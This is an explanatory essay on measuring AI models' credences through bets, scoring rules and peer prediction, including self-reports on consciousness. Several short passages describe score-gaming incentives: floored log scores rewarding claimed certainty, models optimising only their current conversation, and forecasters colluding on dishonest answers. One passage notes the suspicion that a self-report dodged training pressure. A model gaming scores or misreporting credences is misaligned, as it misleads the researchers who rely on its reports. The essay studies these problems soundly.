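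Counting a model's answers has a similar limit. If a model answers "yes" 20 times out of 20, the observed frequency is 1, but a model with an 86 per cent chance of saying "yes" would do the same about one time in twenty. *Modeling the Joint Distribution of Box Score Statistics* (2026), a study of basketball forecasts, adjusts such frequencies using Laplace's rule, which turns 20 out of 20 into 21/22, or 95.5 per cent, and 200 out of 200 into 99.5 per cent. The rule avoids a frequency of exactly 1, but when the answers are unanimous, the result depends only on how many times the experimenter asked.

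*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) extrapolates from the ten prompts in a test set that are most likely to produce some unwanted output. It fits a straight line to their probabilities on a suitable scale and extends the line to predict the highest probability among a million prompts. The predictions were often accurate, though they depend heavily on those ten prompts. An experimenter could extend a model's acceptance curve in the same way, but this would assume that the model responds to odds of a million to 1 much as it does to odds of 100 to 1.

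### Small probabilities and small stakes

Suppose Anna's credence that a dam will fail next year is one in a million. A ticket that pays 1 point if the dam fails is worth 0.000001 points to her. If she pays 0.0001 points for it, as though the probability were 1 in 10,000, she expects to lose about 0.0001 points. If she paid 0.51 points for a similar ticket on a fair coin, she would expect to lose 0.01 points, about a hundred times as much.

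Yet the two opinions about the dam differ greatly. To move from one in a million to one in ten thousand, Anna would need evidence that is about 100 times as probable if the dam will fail as if it will not. Evidence that strong would move her from 50 to 99 per cent on another question.

Scoring rules have the same weakness to different degrees. If Anna reports 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million, her expected loss under the Brier rule is about 0.00000001 points. Under the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, she loses about 0.00009 points, nearly ten thousand times as much but still very little. If the ticket paid a million points, Anna would lose 99 points by mispricing it, but the experimenter would again have to assume that she values each point equally, up to a million.

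The forum question *Is there a nice way to bet on large-evidence, small-probability differences?* concerns this problem. Its author wanted a bet that rewards people for getting the log-odds right (the logarithm of *c*/(1 − *c*)). On that scale, the step from 1 in 1,000,000 to 1 in 10,000 is about as large as the step from 50 to 99 per cent. The author suggested looking for a hidden variable to which the two sides assign different but less extreme probabilities.

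Suppose Anna and an engineer agree that a dam can fail only if its foundations are cracked, and that a crack would have a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a failure next year. The engineer puts the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, so his credence in a crack must be 50 per cent. Anna puts it at 1 in a million, so hers must be 0.5 per cent. They can bet on the crack at 10 to 1, with both expecting a profit, and settle the bet by having a diver inspect the foundations. A bet on the crack would not help if they agreed on the chance of a crack but disagreed about how likely it was to cause a failure.

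According to one reply to the question, large sums depend on small price movements in securities trading, but transaction costs rule out most other wagers. Bets with a model in imaginary points have almost no transaction costs, but a ten-thousandth of a point may be too little to affect the model's answer.

### Whether an open question deserves a zero

The philosophers David Lewis and Brian Skyrms argued in 1980 that a rational agent gives a probability of 0 only to what it has ruled out entirely, a principle called regularity. One argument for it comes from Bayes's rule, which tells an agent with new evidence to multiply the odds of a claim by how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Evidence a million times more probable if a dam fails than if it doesn't would raise Anna's credence in a failure from one in a million to about 50 per cent. If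 she had started at 0, her credence would stay at 0. Lewis wrote that such a person "would stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence".

Skyrms also gave a betting argument. If Anna's credence that the dam will fail is 0, her fair price for a ticket that pays out if it fails is zero, so she should be willing to give such tickets away. She could then lose money but could not win any. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* (2018) calls this an almost-Dutch book, because she loses only if the dam fails.

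Critics of regularity point to an infinite series of coin tosses. The probability that a fair coin lands heads 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, and each further toss halves it. The probability that it lands heads forever must be smaller than all of these probabilities, and the only ordinary number that small is 0. Yet an endless run of heads seems as possible as any other particular sequence.

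Lewis and Skyrms replied that an endless run of heads has an infinitesimal probability, greater than 0 but smaller than every positive ordinary number. In 2007 Williamson argued that the probability must be 0 even if infinitesimals are allowed. He compared "every toss lands heads" with "every toss from the second onwards lands heads". Both describe an endless run of heads, so he thought they must have the same probability, *x*. But the first also requires heads on the opening toss, so its probability must be half that of the second. Hence *x* = *x*/2, which is true only if *x* is 0. In *Timothy Williamson's coin-flipping argument* (2019), Howson rejects the premise that the two runs are equally probable. A defender of infinitesimals can say that the first run is half as probable because it needs one more head. According to Mancosu and Massas, newer theories of infinitesimal probability have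 revived the debate.

Easwaran thinks ordinary numbers are enough, as long as we do not expect them to represent everything about a belief. An agent also has a set of possibilities it has not ruled out, and this set distinguishes an endless run of heads from a contradiction even if both get 0. Another way to distinguish them, which Easwaran and the philosopher Alan Hájek both take seriously, is to use conditional credences. If one of the two is true, it must be the run of heads. Thong (2023), in *Primitive Conditional Probabilities, Subset Relations and Comparative Regularity*, offers a counterexample to both methods, which correctly rank possible events above impossible ones but get another comparison wrong.

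In reply to Skyrms, Easwaran denies that an agent must consider a bet fair whenever its expected value is exactly zero, because the agent can break the tie by considering the possible outcomes. An agent with a credence of 0 in a claim it considers possible should refuse to give away a ticket that pays if the claim is true, but gladly accept one as a gift. If it considers the claim impossible, it has no reason to care either way. Offering a free ticket can therefore test whether an agent has ruled a claim out, although it cannot distinguish a credence of 0 from a tiny positive one.

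He also replies to the charge of stubbornness by pointing out that infinitesimal credences are stubborn too. Multiplying an infinitesimal by any ordinary number gives another infinitesimal, so no ordinary evidence could raise an infinitesimal credence to 1 per cent. This seems acceptable for an endless run of heads, since nobody could observe the whole run, but it would be a fault in an opinion about a dam, where one news report could be strong evidence. So Lewis's argument still seems right to me for the kind of claim an experimenter would use in a bet, and a model with a true credence of 0 in such a claim would be making a mistake.

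### Logic and arithmetic

The laws of probability require a credence of 1 in every logical truth, and they are usually applied to arithmetic in the same way. But someone who has not done the calculation may still be unsure. Suppose Anna thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that 2,047 is a prime number. It equals 23 × 89, so a bookmaker who knows this can sell her a 30-cent ticket that pays $1 if the number is prime, and be sure of keeping the money.

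Whether this is a Dutch book depends on which possibilities count. *The Dutch Book Argument for Regularity* leaves that choice open but notes that each choice yields a different rule for credences. If only mathematically possible cases count, Anna loses in all of them and her credence is incoherent. Easwaran allows an agent's possibilities to include contradictory ones, and Anna's include cases in which 2,047 is prime. The bookmaker then knows more than she does, as he would if he had already seen the result of a race.

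A language model can also make arithmetic mistakes. Suppose it is certain of every multiplication it does but gets one in 10,000 wrong. If it accepts bets that risk 1 point to win 0.00001 points on each answer, then over 10,000 bets it wins about 0.1 points and loses about 1. It would do better to assign each answer a probability of 0.9999, even though a correct product is necessarily correct. An experimenter who wants to measure the model's credence in the arithmetic must also allow for the chance that the model misread the digits.

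### When a model states 0 or 100 per cent

A stated probability of 0 or 100 per cent may just be rounded. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes a test in which a model translates between numbers and phrases such as "unlikely" and then translates the result back. If the model uses only a few distinct numbers, some error is unavoidable, however consistent the model is.

A model that rounds to whole percentages reports any credence below 0.5 per cent as "0%". It can therefore answer "0%" and still consistently accept a bet at 500 to 1, which requires a credence of only about 0.2 per cent. If it accepts at 50 to 1, its implied credence is at least about 2 per cent, which rounding cannot explain. The experimenter can reduce the rounding by asking for the chance as "one in how many?"

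A model that says "100%" but will not stake all its points may doubt the claim slightly. If its credence is 99.7 per cent, Kelly's rule prescribes staking 99.4 per cent of its points at even odds. It may also doubt that the bet will be settled correctly. If it is certain of the claim but thinks that experimenters settle one bet in a hundred wrongly, its chance of winning is 99 per cent, so it should refuse to risk a point for a gain of less than about 0.0101 points. Even a model with no doubts at all would refuse to risk one point to gain 0.01 if it disliked betting as much as losing 0.02 points.

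The experimenter could separate these causes by offering the same stakes on the claim that a ticket drawn from tickets 1 to 100 will have a number from 1 to 100. A model that also refuses this bet probably objects to the terms or distrusts the experimenter. If the model accepts, it more likely refused the original bet because it doubts the original claim or the record that settles it.

Errors in settling questions also affect scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) considers yes-or-no questions with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a fraction η of the answers recorded wrongly. Under the logarithmic score, a forecaster who reports the true probabilities does worse on average than one who never goes below 2η/(1 + 2η) or above 1 minus that amount. With 1 per cent of the answers wrong, these limits are about 2 and 98 per cent. The average gain is only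 about 0.0002, but it is larger on extreme questions. When the true probability is 1 in 10,000, the recorded answer will be "yes" about 1 per cent of the time, so 1 per cent is the best report.

Even with perfect records, the logarithmic score is a problem for extreme reports. A report of *x* scores ln *x* if the claim is true, and this falls without limit as *x* approaches 0. A single wrong report of 0% therefore gives an AI model an average score of minus infinity, however good its other forecasts are. To avoid this, analysts clip the reports, moving extreme values to a fixed limit. Smolin and Wilder treated reports below 0.0001 as 0.0001 and reports above 0.9999 as 0.9999, but only when calculating how probable the reports were under their statistical model. This keeps a report of 0% from breaking the calculation, but they chose the 0.0001 limit themselves, and it gives no further information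 about what the AI model believed.

Clipping matters more in training because the score then shapes the model. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on news questions with five scoring rules. They clipped all probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the worst logarithmic score was about −6.9. They note that clipping penalizes overconfidence about improbable events less than the unclipped score would. Clipping also removes any reason for the model to distinguish one in 10,000 from one in a million, since both count as 0.001.

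Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AlphaBet* that a logarithmic score with a floor on the probabilities is no longer exactly proper. Suppose the score raises probabilities below 0.001 to 0.001 and leaves higher ones unchanged. A forecaster with a credence of 0.998 expects a score of −0.0144 from reporting it honestly and −0.0138 from reporting 1. Reporting 1 scores better because the floor caps the penalty for being wrong, so training with this score would reward the model for claiming certainty.

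Calibration tests can't easily show whether a model's smallest probabilities are right. On the 965 questions that Turtel and colleagues held back for testing, the model trained on the logarithmic score had the smallest average gap between forecasts and outcomes, at 4.3 percentage points, compared with 11.0 before training. But if all 965 events had a true probability of 0.001, there would be a 38 per cent chance that none of them happened, and a forecaster who gave each one 0.0001 would then look just as good as one who gave the correct 0.001.

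### Lotteries and conditional bets

The experimenter can avoid assuming that a million points are worth a million times as much as one by comparing the bet with a reference lottery that has the same prize. To test whether Anna's credence in the dam failure is below 1 in 10,000, the experimenter lets her choose between winning the prize if the dam fails and winning it if one particular ticket is drawn out of 10,000. Her credence is one in a million, so she should choose the lottery.

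She has little reason to choose carefully, though. With a prize of 100 points, the wrong choice lowers her expected winnings by about 0.01 points. Raising the prize to a million points raises this loss to 99 points, if she values every point equally. For the agent who has 100 points and values them logarithmically, the wrong choice is still only as bad as losing about 0.09 points. With so little at stake, a model might choose by habit or by the order of the options. The experimenter should first have the model choose between two lotteries, one with a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning and the other with a one in a million chance. If it often picks the second, its choices about the dam are not evidence of its credence at this scale.

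When the advertised chance of winning a lottery is tiny, a model's credence that it will win also depends heavily on how much it trusts the experimenter. Suppose a model thinks there is 1 chance in 1,000 that the experimenter has mixed up the tickets, and that it would then win half the time. This adds 0.0005 to its credence that it will win. If the advertised chance is one in a million, that addition is 500 times as large.

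Another repair is to split the claim into steps. Take the claim that an older dam will fail next year and flood the town below it. The experimenter first measures the model's credence that the dam will fail, say 0.001. Then comes a conditional bet, which goes ahead only if the dam fails and otherwise returns the stakes. If the lowest odds the model accepts on a flood are 1.5 to 1, its credence in a flood given a failure is 0.4. The credence in the whole claim is

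0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004.

The second step uses odds that are easy to understand, but the first still needs a bet at about 999 to 1. The experimenter can split that step too, for instance into three steps with a probability of 0.1 each, but errors then multiply. If the model overstates each probability as 0.12, the product is 0.0017 instead of 0.001. The experimenter must also include every way the claim could come true, because leaving one out makes the total too low.

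Splitting doesn't increase the penalty for carelessness, either. If the model prices the conditional flood ticket at 0.5 points instead of 0.4, it loses an average of 0.1 points when the bet goes ahead, which happens once in 1,000 times. Its expected loss is 0.0001 points, the same as if it had priced the whole claim at 0.0005 instead of 0.0004. Splitting can still help if models handle a probability of 0.4 better than one of 0.0004, which an experimenter could check on events with known frequencies.

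If the model's credence that the dam will fail is exactly 0, the product is 0 regardless of the model's credences about floods. The model also expects the experimenter to cancel every bet on the flood, so it can name any price for the conditional ticket without expecting a loss.

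## Questions that cannot be settled

A bet pays out only when someone has established whether the claim was true. That is easy for rainfall records, exam answers and diagnoses, but people also put claims like these to AI systems:

| What goes wrong | Example | Effect on a bet |
|---|---|---|
| The answer comes too late | Sea level will be a metre higher in 2150 than in 2020 | The bettor may not be there to collect |
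| Evidence can settle it only one way | Nothing ever travels faster than light | The bet can lose but never finally win |
| The prize is worthless if the claim is true | Humans will die out by 2100 | Nobody can enjoy the winnings |
| The terms are vague | AI will transform medicine by 2030 | The two sides may disagree about who won |
| No procedure is agreed | Claude is conscious; eating meat is wrong | Nobody has the authority to name the winner |
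| The mathematics is undecidable | The continuum hypothesis | No proof or disproof will arrive |

The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. The standard axioms of set theory, if they are consistent, can neither prove nor refute it.

Careful wording helps with vague terms, but it can change what the bet is about. After Remmelt and Abramovitch defined an AI crash by revenue figures, their odds reflected beliefs about revenue.

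### Late payments and cancelled bets

Suppose Anna's credence is 0.6 that the world's population will exceed nine billion on 1 January 2040. She can buy a ticket now that pays one euro on that date if it does, but a euro in 2040 is worth only half as much to her as a euro today. The ticket is therefore worth 0.6 × 0.5, or 30 cents, to her, and the experimenter infers a credence of 0.3.

The experimenter can correct this by also offering a ticket against the claim. Anna will pay 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 cents, for it. The two prices add up to 0.5, which is her discount, and dividing 0.3 by 0.5 recovers her credence of 0.6. Alternatively, the experimenter can wait until 2040 to collect her stake, so that the discount affects the gain and the loss equally.

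Both corrections fail if the waiting time depends on the answer. Take the claim that someone will walk on Mars by 2100. If it is true, Anna might collect in the 2040s, when a euro is worth half as much to her as it is now. If it is false, a ticket against it pays out only in 2100, when a euro is worth, say, a tenth as much. With a credence of 0.6, she would pay 30 cents for a ticket on the claim and 4 cents for a ticket against it. Dividing the first price by the sum of the two would then give 0.30/0.34, or about 0.88, instead of 0.6.

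A language model could discount later points far more steeply than Anna does, since its conversation may end minutes after the offer. If it places no value on them, it will pay nothing for either ticket.

Some bets may never be settled at all. Suppose Anna's credence is 0.6 that a company hid the results of a safety test, and the experimenter will return the stakes if the truth does not come out. She thinks there is a 0.1 chance of it coming out if the company hid the results, and a 0.5 chance of an audit clearing the company if it did not. She therefore expects to win with probability 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and to lose with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20. Her lowest acceptable odds are 0.20/0.06, or 3.33 to 1, and the implied credence is

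0.06 / (0.06 + 0.20) = 0.23.

This is her credence that the company hid the results given that the truth comes out. It would equal 0.6 if the truth were equally likely to come out whether or not the company hid them. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, makes the related point that scoring rules still reward honesty when the experimenter checks only some of the answers. For example, scientists could forecast whether each of ten studies will replicate, knowing that someone will repeat only one of them.

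A second bet, on whether the truth will come out at all, would reveal Anna's probability of 0.26 for that. From the two bets together, the experimenter could work out that she gives 0.06 to "hidden and discovered" and 0.20 to "not hidden and cleared". The remaining 0.74 covers cases that nobody ever settles, and no bet shows how she divides it, so her credence could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.80.

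A universal law is an extreme case, because a bet on it can never be won. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, reverse the order of payment for such claims. In their example, "Bob is immortal", the buyer of a ticket receives a dollar immediately and has to return it if Bob dies. To a buyer with a credence of 0.6, the ticket is worth 1 − 0.4 dollars, or 60 cents, which matches the credence.

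The reversed ticket has the opposite bias when evidence is slow or missing. If Anna has a credence of 0.6 in a physical law, and thinks physicists would have a 50 per cent chance of ever finding an exception if it were false, the ticket is worth 1 − 0.4 × 0.5, or 80 cents, to her. Discounting a later repayment by half would have the same effect.

### Betting on a judge

If the two sides appoint a judge, the agent is betting on the verdict. Let *y* be the agent's probability that the judge will say "yes" if the claim is true, and *n* its probability that the judge will say "yes" if the claim is false. The odds then reveal

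*c* × *y* + (1 − *c*) × *n*.

With a credence of 0.6, *y* = 0.9 and *n* = 0.3, this is 0.66. An experimenter who knew *y* and *n* could recover the credence as (0.66 − 0.3)/(0.9 − 0.3). But *y* and *n* are the agent's own opinions of the judge, and a judge has no record of past accuracy on questions that nobody has settled.

Judges could disagree widely about whether an AI system is conscious. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines evidence about 2024 language models according to several theoretical stances. Each calculation starts from a probability of 1/6 that the models are conscious. The median result is 0.02 under a stance based on similarity to biological organisms and 0.57 under one based on cognitive complexity. The paper warns against taking the exact values too seriously, because the starting probability is largely arbitrary.

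Suppose a judge rules that a system is conscious whenever the judge's preferred stance gives a probability above one half. A language model could then bet confidently on "yes" if it knew the judge favoured cognitive complexity, or on "no" if it knew the judge favoured biology, without having any opinion about consciousness. An experimenter can test for this by naming different judges and seeing whether the odds change.

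When a claim is vague, the only credence to measure may be about how the bet will be judged. Someone who knew every fact about hospitals in 2030 could still be unsure whether AI had "transformed" medicine, but only because they didn't know how people would use the word.

### What models say about themselves

Anthropic, which develops Claude, asks its models how likely they are to be moral patients, meaning beings whose interests or experiences matter morally in their own right. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the model's average answer in automated interviews was 41 per cent. An earlier model, Claude Mythos 5, had given 24 per cent.

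Anthropic attributes the difference mainly to Opus 5 being more willing to say that a moral patient need not be conscious. If so, the two models may agree about consciousness and disagree about a moral principle. Suppose each gives itself a 20 per cent chance of being conscious and is sure that every conscious being is a moral patient. Mythos 5's figure then implies a 5 per cent chance of being a moral patient if it is not conscious (0.20 + 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.24). For Opus 5, the corresponding chance is 26 per cent.

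For the same reason, the 41 per cent is not comparable with the 15 to 20 per cent that Claude Opus 4.6 gave itself. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Isn't Sure About Claude AI Consciousness* describes the latter figure as a probability of being sentient.

In three longer interviews, Anthropic gave Opus 5 internal documents and a draft of the system card, and its answers fell to between 15 and 35 per cent. Anthropic suggests that the model may have anchored on Mythos 5's answers, which it had read. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, calls this "stacking the deck" and suspects that the higher figure was a way around pressure not to claim consciousness. Either explanation would make the stated probability a poor guide to the model's credence, but neither Anthropic nor thezvi tests one against the other.

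Ninety-seven per cent of Opus 5's responses included a warning that its reports about itself were unreliable, and 74 per cent included a warning that training might have made its answers positive. Anthropic considers the concern valid but doesn't count the warnings as evidence of distortion, because the model may have learned them from discussions in its training data.

Smaller open models give a different answer. In *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, Kaiser and Enderby (2026) asked models with between 0.6 billion and 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions about consciousness. The models consistently said that humans are conscious and that they themselves are not. Kaiser and Enderby then used three types of classifier, trained on the models' internal activity, to look for a belief that contradicted these denials, and found no clear evidence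 of one. This approach tests whether a denial is sincere, not whether it is correct, and it works only if the classifiers can recognise a belief on this subject.

### A referee who knows everything

An experimenter could compare such statements with bets by asking the model to imagine that an all-knowing referee will immediately announce the truth and award the points. This removes the delay, the missing evidence and the judge's bias, so an agent with a credence of 0.6 should again accept any odds above 0.67 to 1.

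One objection is that no one can settle the bet, so the answer is just another verbal report. People often choose differently when nothing is at stake. Lehmann describes an experiment by Weaver and Prelec in which people asked hypothetically said they would donate 77 per cent of their earnings. When the donations were real, people gave 44 per cent. Part of that gap must come from wanting to look generous, which would not affect a bet on a mathematical conjecture but might affect a bet on a moral claim.

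A language model's bet on rain in Vienna is also only text, but the experimenter can use a weather record to award the points and to check whether the model would have gained or lost. Nobody can do either when an imaginary referee settles the bet.

The imaginary bet is still useful as a second way to ask for a model's credence. If a model states 41 per cent but accepts no less than 4 to 1 from the referee, which implies 20 per cent, at least one of the numbers does not measure its credence. If the numbers agree, the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model can work out the odds from the probability it would have stated, even when the two questions are asked in separate conversations.

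The referee also needs a rule for questions that have no answer. Suppose Anna gives 0.4 to the continuum hypothesis being true, 0.1 to its being false, and 0.5 to there being no fact of the matter. Her implied credence is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, if the referee cancels the bet when there is no fact of the matter, but 0.4 if the referee pays only when the hypothesis is true and otherwise keeps the stake. Moral claims raise the same problem for anyone who doubts that there are moral facts.

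The referee also cannot settle a bet on the claim that nobody will ever know whether Claude was conscious, because announcing whether it was would make the claim false.

### Bets on extinction

Lehmann describes an employee who will be paid at the end of the quarter for forecasting whether her firm goes bankrupt. If it does, she will receive nothing, so she should report a probability of zero whatever she believes. An agent that values points only while people exist has the same incentive when forecasting human extinction, and a larger prize does not remove it.

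The repair is to pay the agent first. Someone who expects humanity to survive gives the agent 100 points now, and the agent repays *R* points in 2050 if people still exist. Let δ be the value of a point in 2050 compared with a point today. At the highest repayment the agent will accept, 100 = (1 − *c*) × δ × *R*, and so

*c* = 1 − 100 / (δ*R*).

If the agent has a credence of 0.2 in extinction and does not discount, it will promise to repay up to 125 points, and the formula returns 0.2. If it values later points half as much as present ones, it will promise up to 250, and an experimenter who ignored the discount would infer a credence of 0.6. With the same discount, even an agent certain of survival would promise up to 200 points and appear to have a credence of 0.5.

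Comparing this with an ordinary loan does not reveal the discount, because the borrower repays an ordinary loan only if people still exist, too. The agent's choices reveal the product (1 − *c*) × δ, but not *c* or δ separately. An agent with a credence of 0.2 in extinction and a δ of 0.5 takes the same loans as one that is certain of survival and has a δ of 0.4.

An experimenter can tell a language model to value points equally no matter when they arrive, which sets its discount factor δ to 1 if the model complies. But a model that optimized only for its score in the current conversation would agree to repay any amount later, so it would appear certain that humanity was about to end.

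### A game in place of an answer

Some claims can be neither confirmed nor refuted by any observation, even though observations bear on them. One is that people will some day stop burning coal for good. After a year without coal, people may start burning it again, and any year in which they burn it may be the last.

Paying such bets according to the evidence so far can give the wrong result. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example of the claim that some number *x* is at least as large as every number *y*. The claim is false because there is no largest number. But among the numbers up to 100, 100 is at least as large as all the others, and the same happens with any other limit. A ticket that paid according to the numbers checked so far would always pay as if the claim were true. They also prove that no computable payment rule approaches the right answer for every claim, once the claims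 may alternate "there is" and "for every" often enough.

Their solution is a game between a Verifier and a Falsifier, adapted from the logician Jaakko Hintikka. The Verifier chooses an example wherever the claim contains "there is", and the Falsifier chooses wherever it contains "for every". In the example, the Verifier goes first and might name 1,000. The Falsifier replies with 1,001. Anyone can check that 1,000 is smaller, so the Falsifier wins the dollar. Since the Falsifier can always name a larger number, the right to play as Verifier is worth nothing, which is the correct price for a false claim.

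We can describe the same game with tickets. The owner of a ticket on a "there is" claim may exchange it for a ticket on particular examples. The owner of a ticket on a "for every" claim must accept the examples an opponent picks. Players may name any finite number of examples at once, and the exchanges continue until the ticket is on a claim that people can check.

For coal, the Verifier might name 2150 and the Falsifier 2170, and the result would depend on whether anyone burned coal in 2170. Suppose Anna's credence is 0.6 that coal use will end for good some day, but only 0.5 that it will have ended by 2150. If it hasn't ended by then, she thinks the Falsifier has a 90 per cent chance of naming a later year in which people burn coal. As Verifier, she would expect to win with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55. Her price reflects her chance of winning the game, which depends partly on both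 players' skill. She also still has to wait until 2170 for the bet to be settled.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove their main result for an idealised market whose traders are computer programs with unlimited time to trade. The price of a claim approaches one dollar if some program can win as Verifier against every opposing program, and zero if some program can always win as Falsifier. But a claim can be true even if no program can find the winning moves. The price of such a claim still converges, but the theorem does not give the limit.

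Logical induction, a theory that Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, also uses a market of programs. A ticket on a mathematical claim pays one dollar when a theorem-proving program proves the claim. If that were the only rule, tickets on an undecidable claim, such as the continuum hypothesis, and on its negation would both be worthless. Logical induction therefore also counts what a trader's tickets must be worth together. Exactly one of the continuum hypothesis and its negation is true in standard logic, so a pair of tickets, one on each, must be worth one dollar. The prices of the two tickets add up to 1 in the long run, even though neither ticket will ever pay.

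Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh object that logical induction depends on a particular set of axioms and does not explain why anyone should trust them. It also does not use the link between "there is an *x* with this property" and the claims about each particular *x*, which their game does use. But a game in which players name whole numbers cannot settle the continuum hypothesis, because that claim is about infinite sets. Both theories describe how prices should behave in a market that runs forever, and neither provides a way to infer one agent's credence from its bets.

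Some claims fit neither theory because no future observation will reveal whether they are true. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give the example "Bob committed the crime". The claim is still connected to things that people can observe, such as whether office supplies go missing after someone hires him. Suppose Anna thinks this has a 30 per cent chance of happening if Bob is guilty and a 10 per cent chance if he is innocent. If she pays 22 cents for a ticket that pays one euro if supplies go missing, her credence in his guilt is (0.22 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10), or 0.6. But the experimenter has to rely on Anna's statements for the 30 and 10 per cent, because a bet that depended on Bob's guilt could not be settled.

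### Comparing answers with each other

An experimenter can check whether a model's probabilities are coherent without knowing any of the answers. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) bases such a check on de Finetti's theorem that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no Dutch book against it exists. A model that passes would also pass any other test of coherence on the same probabilities. If a model fails, the size of the failure is the profit that a Dutch book guarantees, a measure that Andrews and Sarkar calculated for forecasts of stock prices.

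Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.20 to being conscious and 0.25 to being both conscious and a moral patient. The second figure is too high, because the model cannot be both without being conscious. A trader sells the model a ticket on "both" for 25 cents and buys one on "conscious" from it for 20 cents. Whenever the trader has to pay out on the first ticket, the second pays the trader the same amount, so the trader keeps at least 5 cents even if no one ever discovers whether the model is conscious.

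Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, measure the conflict between estimates by their distance from the nearest coherent set. If a model gives 0.7 to a claim and 0.5 to its negation, the nearest coherent pair by squared distance is 0.6 and 0.4. The correction improves the model's score whichever answer is right:

| | Squared error if the claim is true | Squared error if the claim is false |
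|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| Corrected: 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

Hess and Levine cite a theorem by Predd and colleagues that such an improvement exists for every proper scoring rule, but the nearest coherent set depends on the rule. For example, if a model answers the same question with 0.40 in one conversation and 0.01 in another, the compromise is 0.21 using squared distance and 0.08 using a measure based on the logarithmic score, which gives more weight to extreme answers.

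They also propose applying the measure inside a language model. Several small classifiers would each estimate the model's credence from a different layer, using different wordings of related claims. If the estimates are nearly consistent, an observer might say the model has beliefs about those claims. If they conflict badly, either the model has no such beliefs or the classifiers have missed the relevant activity. This test would be informative for claims about consciousness or morality, where a model might readily give a number without having a stable opinion.

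Coherence leaves a model's credences almost entirely open. A model can coherently give 0.41 to being a moral patient and 0.59 to not being one, or 0.01 and 0.99. Andrews stresses that coherent probabilities can be terrible, and that calibration is a separate test, which does require answers. He cites work by Paleka and colleagues in which more consistent forecasts were also more accurate. That is some reason to prefer a consistent model, but they could find the connection only on questions that had answers.

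A model can also give consistent answers in one role and different ones in another. Andrews therefore suggests assigning a single role, such as a weather forecaster, for each set of questions, which means the check covers only that role.

### Paying for agreement

The remaining methods pay each forecaster according to what other forecasters say. In the simplest version, two people earn a reward when their answers match. Lehmann gives the example of two people labelling a photograph of an Iberian lynx. Someone who recognises the species should still write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the full name. The payment therefore encourages people to guess the common answer rather than report what only they know.

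Peer prediction tries to correct this by rewarding answers that help to predict another person's answer. Suppose Anna and a second forecaster start with a credence of 0.5 in a claim, and each receives private evidence that points to the truth 80 per cent of the time. If Anna's evidence says "yes", her credence rises to 0.8. The probability that the other forecaster's evidence also says "yes" is

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

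A program treats Anna's "yes" as a forecast of 0.68 that the other forecaster will say "yes", and her "no" as a forecast of 0.32. It then pays her by the Brier rule. If the other forecaster is honest, Anna can expect to earn more from an honest "yes" (0.78) than from a false "no" (0.65). But if both of them always say "yes", whatever their evidence, each receives 0.90.

In an experiment by Gao and colleagues that Lehmann reviews, players of a repeated peer-prediction game soon coordinated on dishonest answers that paid more than honest ones. A group that received a fixed payment answered more honestly. The game was very simple and honesty took no effort, so the result may not carry over to difficult forecasts.

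Karger and colleagues had more success with a related method. They told some participants that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of highly skilled forecasters. These participants were significantly more accurate than people paid a fixed amount, and about as accurate as people paid according to the real outcomes. Still, after reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann concludes that the evidence is too weak to recommend using them yet. Most are so complicated that participants cannot see why honest answers would earn them more, and many experimenters simply assured them that they would, which often worked regardless of the payment rule.

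Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, let forecasters report one after another, with each seeing all the earlier reports. After every report, the market closes with a fixed probability. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee. Everyone else is paid for moving the forecast towards the final one, *r*. Someone who changes it from *q* to *x* receives

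*r* × ln(*x*/*q*) + (1 − *r*) × ln((1 − *x*)/(1 − *q*)).

If Anna moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.6 and the market closes at 0.7, she gains 0.06. If she moves it to 0.4 instead, she loses 0.10. Someone who only repeats the previous forecast gains nothing.

The final forecaster's report is used in place of the truth because that forecaster has seen the most evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is then an equilibrium, meaning that no forecaster can expect to gain by lying if the others are honest. The proof assumes that the forecasters are rational, start from the same probabilities, and each have evidence that is independent of the others' evidence given the truth. It also assumes that enough forecasters follow Anna for her report to have little influence on the final one.

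*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (January 2026) applied peer prediction to language models. It scored the answers of three Llama 3.1 models, with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using another small model, Mistral 7B, as the expert. Across 85 domains, scores were higher for larger models and in domains where the answers were more accurate. In theory, peer prediction should work only on models trained to earn high scores, but such training seemed to change Llama's behaviour very little, so the method may also work on models without it.

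Those results come from questions with known answers, on which better models are more often right. Nobody knows whether larger models are more often right about consciousness or morality. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so their evidence is far from independent. If they have all learned the same mistake about consciousness, each can predict the others' answers well, and peer prediction will reward them for repeating it.
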